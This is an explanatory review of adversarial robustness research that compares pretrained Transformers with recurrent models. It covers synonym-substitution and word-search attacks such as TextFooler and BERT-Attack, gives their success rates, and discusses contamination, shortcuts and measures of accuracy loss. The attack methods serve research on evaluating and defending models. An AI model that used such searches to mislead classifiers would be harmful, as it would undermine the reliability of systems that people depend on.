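# Why larger pretrained language models lose less accuracy under perturbation: robustness or memorisation

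## What has been observed, and which explanations compete?

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Researchers usually judge one by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Many also measure how far the score falls when they alter the items. Here, "loss" means this fall in score, not the quantity that a network minimises during training. Large pretrained Transformers, which first learn from general text, usually keep more of their score than older recurrent networks do. Researchers disagree about why. The newer models may cope better with unusual wording, they may have seen the test items before, or the tests may be easier than they look.

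Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, tested a recurrent model on a film review that opens by calling a movie "funny as hell, yet strange" and ends with "highly recommended for some senseless fun". The model classified the review as positive with 96.72% confidence. When they replaced "funny" with "laughable", it classified the review as negative with 74.78% confidence, although most people who read to the end would still call it favourable. In general, a pretrained Transformer such as BERT (Google, 2018) would more often keep the positive label, but Ren and colleagues did not run one on this review.

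Small edits can also change the predictions of transformers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a BERT model that rates "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" becomes "films". *Geometry matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports some reviews where swapping one word changes BERT's prediction, and others where the prediction stays the same after many simultaneous swaps.

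### Recurrent models, self-attention and pretraining

Both kinds of network begin by turning each word into a list of numbers, its vector. A recurrent model then goes through the text word by word and carries a running state, which is another list of numbers. In the simplest version the state after word i is

zᵢ = σ(Axᵢ + Bzᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the vector of word i, zᵢ₋₁ is the previous state, A and B are tables of learned numbers, and σ is a fixed function that keeps the values in range. The most common recurrent model, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates that control how much of the old state carries over. A bidirectional LSTM, the type in the film-review case, also makes a second pass from right to left. Since each state feeds the next, a change to the third word alters the state at the third word and at every word after it.

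Self-attention computes a score for every pair of words i and j instead of keeping a running state. The score is sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ), where Q and K are again tables of learned numbers. The model converts the scores of word i into positive weights that add up to one, and the new vector of word i is the weighted sum of the (transformed) vectors of all the words. A Transformer is a stack of such layers.

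*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that self-attention can make a model more robust. If one word changes, only one attention score changes for each of the other words, whereas in a recurrent model every later state shifts. The argument assumes that the word vectors are well scattered, so that the altered score moves little for most words. The change also spreads through the sentence in later layers, so only experiments can show how much of the benefit reaches the final answer.

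A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a BERT model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. It compared this model with an LSTM that has a single layer of 150 units and, by a rough count, fewer than half a million parameters outside its table of word vectors.

Pretraining is training on large amounts of general text before any specific task. BERT, for instance, learned largely by filling in hidden words. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. With the most recent large language models, researchers often skip fine-tuning and put the task into a written instruction, the prompt. Recurrent models in these comparisons usually train only on the labelled examples, but they seldom start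 entirely from scratch, so their difference from pretrained models is one of degree. Jin and colleagues, for example, gave their LSTM word vectors that other researchers had computed from 6 billion words or word-pieces of encyclopedia and news text.

### The tasks that recur

In sentiment classification, the model labels a review of a film, restaurant or product as positive or negative. Random guessing gets about half the reviews right when the two labels are equally common.

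In natural language inference, also called textual entailment, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives the pair one of three labels. Take the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which Jin and colleagues use. The hypothesis "a kid is running" must be true if the premise is, so the label is entailment. "A girl is running" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. "The kid is not running" contradicts the premise, so the label is contradiction. Guessing gets about a third right. Three collections of such pairs come up repeatedly. SNLI uses image captions as premises, MultiNLI (MNLI for short) uses text from speech, fiction and government reports, and ANLI uses hypotheses that annotators wrote to try to fool strong models.

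Translation has no single right answer, so researchers score it with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The loss under perturbation is the drop in BLEU.

### Noise, attacks and meaning

Researchers test a model against random noise by altering words at random, for example by adding typos, without regard to how the model responds. Every model therefore faces the same sort of damage. An adversarial attack is instead a search for the change that makes one particular model fail.

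TextFooler, an attack that Jin and colleagues built, is an example of such a search. The program deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how far each deletion lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or that move the sentence too far from the original on an automatic similarity score, and tries the rest. If any of them changes the answer, the search ends. Otherwise the program keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. It needs access only to the model's answers and confidence scores, not its parameters. An altered text X′ counts as a success when F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where F is the model, Sim the similarity score and ε a threshold that the attacker sets.

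An attack approaches the worst case for the model under test, and the altered texts differ from one model to another. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of items the model first got right that it gets wrong after the attack. A model may do well under random typos and badly under attack, so results from one test do not necessarily hold for the other.

Perturbations also differ in what they do to the text. After a meaning-preserving perturbation, such as a typo or a synonym, a human reader still gives the same label. An attacker can change an image too slightly for anyone to see, but Morris and colleagues point out that any edit to text is visible. They propose four constraints that an edit may have to meet: it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, alters few characters, and does not make a reader suspect tampering.

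People have to check whether an edit preserves meaning. Morris and colleagues asked raters whether the changes between two passages kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. They avoided asking whether the passages were "similar", since two sentences that share most of their words can look similar but mean different things. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. One of them changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a model that no longer classifies the text as positive has not obviously made a mistake. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combines human ratings with a probabilistic analysis of four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concludes that 96% to 99%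 of the analysed attacks do not preserve meaning.

Jin and colleagues had reached a more favourable verdict on TextFooler by asking people to label the texts afresh. The labels of original and altered versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of inference items. Part of the difference between the verdicts probably comes from the question people were asked, because a swap can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. Models are scored on labels, so their test is more relevant to robustness, though it would be more reassuring with more than 100 texts per task and more than two judges. In natural language inference, even a mild swap can change the label, as "kid" and "girl" show. "Laughable" is a borderline synonym for "funny", which is one reason to be careful with the film-review result.

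A meaning-destroying perturbation often leaves a human reader unable to give the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, delete every noun, shuffle the words, or remove the premise. Deleting the nouns turns the running-child pair into "a with red is running" and "a is running", and a person can only guess the label. If a model still scores well on such items, it must be using something other than the meaning of the full sentences, perhaps a leftover cue, a stored copy of the item, or general knowledge.

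Maintaining accuracy is desirable when a perturbation preserves the meaning of the input, but it is a warning sign when the perturbation destroys that meaning. Papers use the word "robust" for both cases, which causes much confusion. The warning is weaker for some tasks. For example, a film review with its nouns removed may still contain "awful" and "boring", so a reader could label it correctly.

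The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy (accuracy on the unaltered items) minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. Some researchers prefer retention, the share of its above-chance performance that a model keeps. Others first correct for a model's constant lean towards one answer, which gives centred accuracy. Some studies leave the items intact and change their source. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on short reviews by film critics and test it on long reviews by ordinary viewers. They also call a small drop robustness, but their result does not necessarily carry over to typos or attacks.

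Genuine robustness here means answering unseen items correctly after a change that preserves their meaning. A model that is wrong both before and after the change is stable but not robust. The items must be new because a model could otherwise give a memorised answer regardless of the wording.

### Three things called memorisation

Memorisation, broadly, means answering from stored training text or labels rather than from the content of the input. Researchers and commentators use the word for at least three different processes.

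One explanation is that models have stored test items. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available, so a model may have read the questions that researchers later use to test it. Exposure, or contamination, is the presence of a test item in the pretraining data. It comes in degrees, since a model may have read the item with its label, the item alone, or only the source from which the item's author took a sentence, such as a Wikipedia article. Only the labelled copy includes the answer. Exposure could reduce or increase the accuracy lost under perturbation, since a stored item may help a model recover an answer from fragments or may tie that answer to the exact original wording.

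Memorisation can also mean storing labels from the fine-tuning set. A network with enough parameters can fit its labelled examples one by one, without finding a rule that covers them. This doesn't directly help with test items, which are different texts, and it could well make a model more fragile, because a stored label for one review is of little use on the next.

The remaining sense of memorisation is familiarity with many variants of the same wording. A model trained on billions of words has seen "funny", "hilarious" and "laughable" in thousands of sentences, along with most of the common misspellings. If it then handles a synonym correctly in a review it has never seen, some would call this memorisation and others knowledge of the language, but it meets the definition of genuine robustness given above. The distinction between robustness and memorisation is therefore clear for stored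 test items but much less clear for familiarity with wording.

### Six explanations

Hsieh and colleagues base the argument from self-attention on the arithmetic of attention scores. The argument from parameter count is an analogy with image recognition, where Hendrycks and colleagues note that larger models lose less accuracy when the test images differ from the training images. A larger network might also be better at distinguishing words that matter from words that do not.

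Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that broader pretraining text partly explains the effect, since fewer inputs will be unfamiliar to a model trained on many styles and topics. Fine-tuning is another possible explanation, because labelled examples could teach a model which parts of a text bear on the answer. But fine-tuning could just as easily overwrite useful things the model learned in pretraining.

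The two remaining explanations attribute less ability to the models. If the cause is exposure to test items, the models recognise the items despite the perturbation. If the cause is shortcuts, the perturbation leaves intact a surface cue that predicts the label in that dataset. In a well-known example from natural language inference, the people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often produced contradictions by adding words such as "not", "no" or "never". A classifier can use these words to predict the label without reading the premise, and "the kid is not running" keeps its "not" when the nouns are removed. Unlike a memorised item, a shortcut also works on pairs the model has never seen.

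Talman and Chatzikyriakidis derive opposing predictions from these two explanations. If models rely on stored items, accuracy should fall less on items that occur in the pretraining text than on items that do not, and the difference should be largest on the benchmarks most likely to have leaked. If models rely on shortcuts, accuracy should fall less on items that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, whether or not those items occur in the pretraining text, and this advantage should disappear when the perturbation removes the cue words.

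| Explanation | A finding that would favour it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | A Transformer with no pretraining resists attacks better than a recurrent model of similar size and clean accuracy | A recurrent model with the same pretraining resists attacks just as well |
| Parameter count | In a family of models that share a design and pretraining text, accuracy drops shrink as size grows | Large and small members of such a family have equal drops |
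| Breadth of pretraining text | Of two models alike in design, size and amount of text, the one with more varied text has the smaller drop | Extra variety brings no gain when the amount of text stays fixed |
| Fine-tuning | A pretrained model has a smaller drop after fine-tuning than when it works from a prompt alone, at similar clean accuracy | The prompted model has an equal or smaller drop |
| Exposure to test items | Accuracy falls less on items that occur in the pretraining text than on equally hard items that do not | The drop is just as small on fresh items, which are newer than the model's training data |
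| Shortcuts | Accuracy without nouns holds up best on items with a cue in the hypothesis, and this advantage ends when the cue words go | Accuracy holds up equally well on items that lack such cues |

These explanations are not mutually exclusive, and evidence against one may not affect another. For instance, a small drop in accuracy on fresh items counts against exposure, but shortcuts could still explain it if those items share the old benchmark's style. The explanations also overlap in practice. A larger network can store more items, and fine-tuning on a dataset is one way a model picks up that dataset's shortcuts.

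The most common comparison, a fine-tuned BERT against an LSTM, is poorly suited to distinguishing the competing explanations because the two models differ in design, size and pretraining. Hsieh and colleagues tried to separate these differences by adding a smaller BERT with no pretraining to their sentiment experiment. They gave it only three layers of self-attention because the labelled data were limited, so the two BERT models differ in size as well as pretraining.

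## Do Transformers resist attacks better than recurrent models even without pretraining?

A good test of self-attention's robustness would train a Transformer and a recurrent model on the same labelled examples without pretraining, then attack both in the same way. Hsieh and colleagues came close in 2019. For sentiment classification on Yelp reviews, they trained a bidirectional LSTM, fine-tuned a pretrained BERT, and trained a three-layer BERT from scratch. The unpretrained BERT was the least accurate on unaltered reviews, at 87.3%, against 90.7% for the LSTM and 93.7% for the fine-tuned BERT.

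They then randomly chose 100 test reviews that all three models had classified correctly, and attacked each model by replacing one word per review. If self-attention alone protects a model, the unpretrained BERT should resist these attacks better than the LSTM, despite its lower clean accuracy.

### One replaced word in 100 reviews

The weakest attack puts a random word in a random place. The synonym-list attack starts at the first word, tries each listed synonym, and moves along the review until the model's answer changes. The greedy attack blanks out each word in turn to find the one on which the answer depends most, then tries words from the whole vocabulary in that place, whatever they mean. A constrained version prefers the replacement that least moves the vector of the whole sentence, as a rough way to keep the meaning. The attention attacks replace the word with the highest or the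 lowest attention score. These are the success rates:

| Attack | LSTM | BERT without pretraining | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word with lowest attention | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Word with highest attention | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Greedy | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Greedy, constrained | 78% | 53% | 50% |

Random replacement changes about one answer in a hundred for all three models, so differences between them appear only when a program searches for a weak point. Under the greedy attack, the LSTM does 26 points worse than the unpretrained BERT. With 100 items, the standard error of a rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, and the 26-point gap is about four times its own standard error. Chance in the choice of reviews is unlikely to explain the gap, but chance in training might explain some of it, since the comparison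 uses one trained copy of each model.

Pretraining seems to help against some attacks and not others. The greedy attack defeats the fine-tuned BERT on 52% of reviews and the unpretrained BERT on 53%, but the synonym list defeats them on 6% and 15%. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model which words have similar meanings, which would help against synonyms but not against an arbitrary word in the most influential position. The evidence is weak because the 9-point gap is only about two standard errors and the two models also differ in depth.

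Hsieh and colleagues conclude that self-attentive models are more robust than recurrent ones "whether pre-trained or not". But in one of their own results, replacing the word with the lowest attention score defeats the unpretrained BERT on 32% of reviews and the LSTM on only 16%. They instead compare the models using the best attention attack on each, which defeats the unpretrained BERT on 35% of reviews and the LSTM on 62%. This is a reasonable way to measure what a determined attacker could do, but the advantage does not hold for every attack.

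The 62% is also hard to interpret. The LSTM ends in an attention layer, whose weights set how much each word contributes directly to the vector that the classifier uses. The word with the highest weight is therefore likely to be the one that matters most. For the BERT models, the attention scores came from the first layer, averaged over its 12 heads (parallel sets of attention scores), and the model has more layers between those scores and its answer. The gap may therefore partly measure how much the attention scores reveal about the answer rather than how fragile the answer is. Because the LSTM also has attention, the experiment does not compare a model with attention to one without it.

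### Did the altered reviews keep their labels?

Hsieh and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each review that the constrained greedy attack had altered. The workers' labels matched the original label 52.1% of the time for reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 68.8% of the time for reviews altered to fool the fine-tuned BERT. With two possible labels, random guessing would match 50% of the time.

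So when an attack changed the LSTM's prediction, people often disagreed with the original label too. A rough correction is to multiply each attack success rate by the share of human responses that kept the original label. This gives 78% × 0.521 ≈ 41% for the LSTM and 50% × 0.688 ≈ 34% for the fine-tuned BERT, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 6, roughly one standard error. The correction treats shares of responses as shares of reviews and doesn't account for the mistakes raters would make on unaltered reviews. But it suggests that much of the LSTM's apparent weakness came from invalid examples.

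The attack itself probably caused some of the imbalance. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that distances between BERT's sentence vectors reflect meaning better than distances between the LSTM's. If so, the constraint filtered out more odd replacements for BERT than for the LSTM. One alteration that fooled BERT changed "I truly enjoyed my visit here" to "I truly jammed my visit here", which would confuse a human reader.

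No human labels were collected for the unpretrained BERT, so nobody knows how many of the successful attacks were valid in the comparison that best isolates self-attention.

### Entailment and translation

On MultiNLI, fine-tuned BERT had 83.5% clean accuracy and the LSTM had 76%. The greedy attack succeeded on 75% of items for BERT and 95% for the LSTM, while the synonym-list attack succeeded on 56% and 63%, respectively. Hsieh and colleagues left out the unpretrained BERT because they could not train it to a satisfactory accuracy, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. They also had no budget for a human check on this task, where it was most needed. For example, one item pairs the premise "No, I don't know" with the hypothesis "Yes, I know", a contradiction. The constrained attack changed the hypothesis to "Yes, I renovated", and BERT switched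 to "neutral", which is correct for the new pair but counts as a successful attack.

Hsieh and colleagues compared an LSTM translation model with a Transformer that had no general pretraining. They replaced one word in each sentence with a common typo, which preserves the meaning. The LSTM's BLEU score fell from 25.10 to 13.44, or 54% of its original value, and the Transformer's fell from 34.90 to 26.02, or 75%. In a separate attack, they changed up to three words of a sentence to force a chosen keyword into the translation. This worked on 27.5% of attempts against the LSTM and 10.5% against the Transformer.

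These results favour the Transformer more clearly than the Yelp ones, because a reader can still tell what a misspelled word was meant to be. But Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs, and downloaded a Transformer that others had already trained to translate. The Transformer translated clean text much better, and better or more plentiful training data could explain both its higher score and its smaller drop under attack.

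Transformers and LSTMs differ in more than attention, which further complicates all of these comparisons. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, give some idea of how much the other parts matter, though they measured only clean accuracy. They trained little more than the input and output layers of networks with random weights, then compared accuracy on several tasks. On handwritten digits, the Transformer reached 91.7% and a three-layer LSTM 70.9%. Adding residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged) and position information, both standard in Transformers, raised the LSTM to 92.5%. On a task about nested lists of numbers, the same additions made no difference, and the LSTM stayed at about 17% against the Transformer's 34%. A robustness gap between two such models could likewise come from any of these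 parts.

### The theorem about attention scores

Hsieh and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem, which makes the intuition about attention precise enough to check.

Start with a sentence of words x₁ … xₙ and change the vector of word j from xⱼ to xⱼ + Δ, where Δ has length at most δ. For every other word i, only the score sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) changes, and it changes by

(Qxᵢ)·(KΔ) = xᵢ·v, where v = QᵀKΔ.

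The vector v is the same for every i. Its length is at most Cδ, where C = ‖Q‖‖K‖ and ‖Q‖ is the largest factor by which the table Q can stretch a vector. So when the word vectors have length 1, a score moves by at most Cδ.

Now assume that the word vectors are random points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so the average squared coordinate in any fixed direction is 1/d. The average absolute coordinate can be no larger than the square root of that. Hence

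E|s′ᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ| ≤ Cδ/√d,

where s′ᵢⱼ is the score after the change. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, adds that a change of ε or more has probability at most Cδ/(ε√d). (The published proof gets to 1/√d by a faulty step, as it treats the average coordinates as if their squares added up to 1, when symmetry makes those averages zero. The bound is correct all the same.)

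For a model like BERT with d = 768, √d is about 27.7, so the expected change in a score is at most 3.6% of the worst case. Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a recurrent model, where every state after the perturbation shifts, and conclude that an attacker can influence the recurrent model more easily.

The comparison bounds the size of the change for attention, but for the recurrent model it only notes that a change exists. A similar bound is easy to write down for a recurrent model. Suppose that, in the update zᵢ = σ(Axᵢ + Bzᵢ₋₁), σ never magnifies differences and B shrinks every vector to at most 0.8 of its length. A disturbance then falls to at most 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its original size after ten more words. Whether a trained LSTM behaves like this depends on its gates, and the theorem does not address this. Halloran's *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* proves that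 the recurrence in Mamba, a newer model that also carries a running state, is stable, which roughly means that a small disturbance of the state stays small. Its experiments concerned fine-tuning and reduced numerical precision, not edited text, so they provide little evidence about attacks. The proof does show that recurrence need not amplify a disturbance.

The theorem also covers only the scores before the model turns them into weights, not the model's output. Word i's new vector includes the changed word's vector, in proportion to the weight word i gives it. If word i puts 60% of its weight on "great" and an attacker replaces "great", word i's new vector moves a long way even if every score stays the same. For the replaced word itself, all the scores change.

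The assumption of evenly scattered vectors is especially doubtful for an attack. The bound holds on average for a Δ fixed without regard to the sentence, but an attacker sees the sentence first and can look for a replacement whose v lines up with the words that decide the answer. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced word-pieces in encyclopedia text with ones picked to raise the model's prediction error most. These did more harm than random replacements at the same positions in all six Transformers tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The paper also notes that typos and synonyms can change how a model splits text into pieces. A typo may therefore replace one vector with several and shift everything after it, whereas the theorem allows only one changed vector.

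The theorem covers only one layer with one head, and Hsieh and colleagues' plots of a real BERT confirm that the change spreads in later layers. Relative to their length, the final vectors moved by 0.56 in BERT and 0.83 in the LSTM. That agrees with their account, but this BERT was pretrained, and its figure would also be lower if pretraining had given the original word and its replacement more similar representations.

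The theorem therefore gives a reason why attention might dampen a random change in its first layer, but it does not show that a Transformer resists a targeted change better than a recurrent model.

### Attacks that change several words

Replacing one word is a mild test, and TextFooler, the synonym search by Jin and colleagues, can replace many. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar search, but with a pretrained BERT proposing replacements that fit the surrounding text. Both teams attacked recurrent models and fine-tuned BERT models on 1,000 test items per task. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with an arrow between the values before and after the attack. The recurrent model is an LSTM for the classification tasks and ESIM, which is designed for sentence pairs, for the two inference sets (SNLI and MNLI).

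| Attack and task | Recurrent model | BERT | Words changed (recurrent / BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB film reviews | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 5.1% / 6.1% |
| TextFooler, Yelp reviews | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 10.6% / 13.9% |
| TextFooler, news topics | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 18.6% / 22.0% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 86.5 → 5.1 | 89.4 → 4.0 | 18.1% / 18.5% |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 77.6 → 7.7 | 85.1 → 9.6 | 14.5% / 15.2% |
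| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 89.8 → 10.2 | 98.2 → 12.4 | 2.7% / 2.9% |
| BERT-Attack, Yelp | 96.0 → 1.1 | 97.9 → 8.2 | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 76.2 → 9.6 | 86.4 → 13.2 | 21.7% / 7.4% |

BERT here means the standard version for TextFooler and the larger one for BERT-Attack. After the attacks, BERT is 2 to 13 points more accurate than the recurrent models on every classification task, though the smallest gap (12.4% against 10.2% on IMDB) could be chance. On SNLI it is slightly less accurate. All of these accuracies are far worse than guessing. BERT's design, size and pretraining together help it little against a search that may change as many words as it needs.

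Most of BERT's accuracy loss under TextFooler comes from the attack's search for the most influential words. Jin and colleagues reran the attack with the same share of words replaced, but at random positions. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%.

Li and colleagues describe ESIM as more robust than BERT on MNLI, but this depends on which of two legitimate measures is used. ESIM has the lower accuracy after the attack, 9.6% against 13.2%, but the attack had to change 21.7% of the words to get there, compared with 7.4% for BERT. Changing a fifth of the words in a short text is also likely to change its meaning. In their human check, people labelled 90% of the original MNLI items correctly and 70% of the altered ones, compared with 91% and 85% for film reviews. Li and colleagues guess that ESIM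 benefits from encoding the two sentences separately, which is a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

The altered texts are also specific to the model they were made for. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that fooled the LSTM and gave them to BERT, which classified 87.9% correctly, close to its usual 90.9%. The LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the reviews that fooled BERT, even though TextFooler can reduce its accuracy to 0.3% when attacking it directly. Recurrent models and Transformers both have weak points, mostly in different places, and low accuracy after an attack means that the search found them, not that the model is generally bad with synonyms.

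Altered SNLI pairs that fooled one model were far more likely to fool another. BERT correctly classified 59.3% of the pairs that fooled ESIM, and ESIM correctly classified 54.6% of those that fooled BERT. One reason may be that some edits changed the correct label, as replacing "kid" with "girl" does, so any competent model would be marked wrong on those pairs.

The measured gap between LSTM and BERT can depend on experimental choices that have little to do with either design. In *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans used a genetic algorithm to alter film reviews, and counted an attack as successful only when the model gave the wrong label with at least 70% confidence. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of reviews for the LSTM and 45.5% for BERT when the models had been tuned on the same reviews that were attacked. When Chen and colleagues tuned on one set and attacked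 another, the rates fell to 36.75% and 27%, and the gap shrank from 48 points to about 10. They attribute this to the retuned models being less confident in general, so that the attack reached the 70% threshold less often.

### Both designs trained from scratch on noisy bits

Every BERT in the table above is pretrained, so those attacks cannot separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. Artificial tasks make this possible because a small model can learn them from scratch and the researcher knows the true rule.

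Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained Transformers and LSTMs on strings of zeros and ones. The label depended on a few of the bits, such as which value was in the majority among five particular bits out of 20. In the training data, they flipped each input bit at random with probability p but kept the original labels, then tested on clean strings whether the model had learned the true rule. They trained each design 300 times with different starting weights and settings, so the results don't depend on a single trained copy.

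Transformers and LSTMs both reliably learned to compute the majority of three or five bits when there was no noise. With modest noise, the median Transformer did better than the best of the 300 LSTMs. Transformers also found the rule more often than LSTMs on a parity task, which was to tell whether the number of ones among four chosen bits is odd.

Peters and colleagues explain this by a preference for simple rules, which they measure by sensitivity. The sensitivity I[f] of a rule f is the sum, over all bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the label. For a majority of five bits, one bit decides only if the other four split two against two, which has probability 6/16. The sensitivity is 5 × 6/16 ≈ 1.9. For a parity of four bits every flip changes the label, so the sensitivity is 4. If a model has learned a rule f̂ with error ε on clean strings, then its error on strings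 with flipped bits is at most

ε + p · I[f̂].

With p = 0.05, noise can add at most about 9 percentage points of error to a majority of five and 20 to a parity of four. If two models are equally accurate on clean data, the one that has learned the less sensitive rule has the better guarantee. Unlike the theorem about attention scores, this explanation depends on which rule a model learns in training, not on how a change passes through one layer.

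Earlier experiments gave similar results. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that LSTMs which fit their training data perfectly often learned rules much more sensitive than the true one, whereas Transformers learned rules that matched its sensitivity, even when some training labels were wrong.

Transformers' advantage disappears for other rules. Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 rules at random, each depending on a few bits, and Transformers usually failed to learn them from noisy strings. The Transformers scored nearly as well as possible on new noisy strings but had learned a simpler rule than the true one. LSTMs also failed, because they fitted the noise in the training data. When the rule was a majority over an even number of bits, so that ties made one label more common, the gap between the median Transformer and the best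 LSTM almost disappeared.

Random bit flips are very different from attacks on sentences, but the idea still makes a prediction that can be compared with the language results. A single word rarely decides whether a long review is positive, so sentiment is probably a rule of low sensitivity. In inference, a single word such as "not" can change the answer, so the sensitivity is higher and a preference for simple rules should help less. TextFooler's results fit this loosely, since BERT keeps an advantage over the recurrent models on reviews and loses most of it on inference, but pretraining could produce the same pattern. A preference for simple rules could also hurt a Transformer on language tasks by drawing it towards a shortcut that works on most of the training examples.

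### Recurrent models pretrained on the same text

If self-attention makes Transformers more robust, a recurrent model with the same pretraining should still be more fragile. For years there were no suitable recurrent models to test this, because LSTMs were slow to train on very large amounts of text. Newer designs such as RWKV and Mamba make the comparison possible. RWKV is a recurrent network built for fast training. Mamba is a state-space model that updates a running state word by word and uses each input to control how much of the old state it keeps.

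According to *Mamba* (2023), Mamba, RWKV and the Pythia Transformers were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, for 300 billion tokens each. At about 3 billion parameters, RWKV and Pythia score within four points of each other on every standard task in the comparison. Unlike BERT and the LSTM, they are therefore matched in pretraining text and nearly matched in size and clean accuracy. One remaining difference is that RWKV trained on passages half as long. Testing this pair on the same typos and synonym attacks would be a much better test than any in the 2019 and 2020 papers.

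The existing tests of such models provide weaker evidence. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that inserting certain phrases cut a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba's score on questions about scientific abstracts by 62% on average, while the average score of a Pythia model of the same size did not fall. But on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Pythia scored 0.03 before any insertion and Mamba scored 0.24, so Pythia's score had almost no room to fall.

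The same problem affects a test with noisy spelling. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) compares a Transformer with a fast-weight model, which updates a running memory as it reads. Both were tested on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Averaged over clean versions and versions with noise such as deleted letters and random capitals, the fast-weight model scored 28.87% and the Transformer 27.73%. Guessing gives 25%, and both models are so close to that level that we can't conclude anything about attention from the one-point difference.

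*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) reports the largest gap in favour of attention, on forecasting market returns from numerical data. A small adversarial change to the inputs raised the Transformer's squared error from 0.00183 to 0.00341 and Mamba's from 0.00184 to 0.03138. The study does not call the Transformer more robust, because neither model could forecast returns with any real skill. A small increase does not by itself show robustness, since a model that ignored its inputs would have no rise in error.

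## Does a smaller drop in accuracy mean a more robust model?

A smaller drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean a more robust model. A model that starts with low accuracy cannot fall far, and most comparisons between recurrent models and pretrained Transformers set a weaker model against a stronger one. Which of the two looks more robust can then depend on how researchers express the drop.

### Five ways to express a loss

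Let s_clean be a model's accuracy on the unaltered items, s_pert its accuracy on the perturbed items, and c the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/k when k labels are equally common. The usual measures are:

- accuracy drop: s_clean − s_pert, in points
- relative drop: (s_clean − s_pert) / s_clean
- accuracy after attack: s_pert, when the perturbations come from an attack
- attack success rate: the share of initially correct items that the attack turns into errors
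- retention: R = 100 (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Under attack, the relative drop and the attack success rate are normally the same number. An attacker skips items the model already gets wrong, so accuracy after the attack is s_clean × (1 − attack success rate). Under random noise the two can differ, because a typo sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Take two models on a task with three labels, where guessing gets 33.3%.

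| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy drop | 30 points | 20 points |
| Relative drop | 33% | 33% |
| Retention | 47% | 25% |

Model A's accuracy falls from 56.7 to 26.7 points above guessing. Model B's falls from 26.7 to 6.7 points above guessing, so it loses three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Yet B has the smaller accuracy drop, and the two models' relative drops are equal.

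The same thing happens with real models. In experiments by Li and colleagues, BERT-Attack cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 89.8% to 10.2%, and BERT's from 98.2% to 12.4%. The LSTM looks more robust if we compare accuracy drops, because its drop is 6 points smaller. BERT looks more robust if we compare accuracy after the attack or the attack success rate, which is marginally lower for BERT (87.4% against 88.6%).

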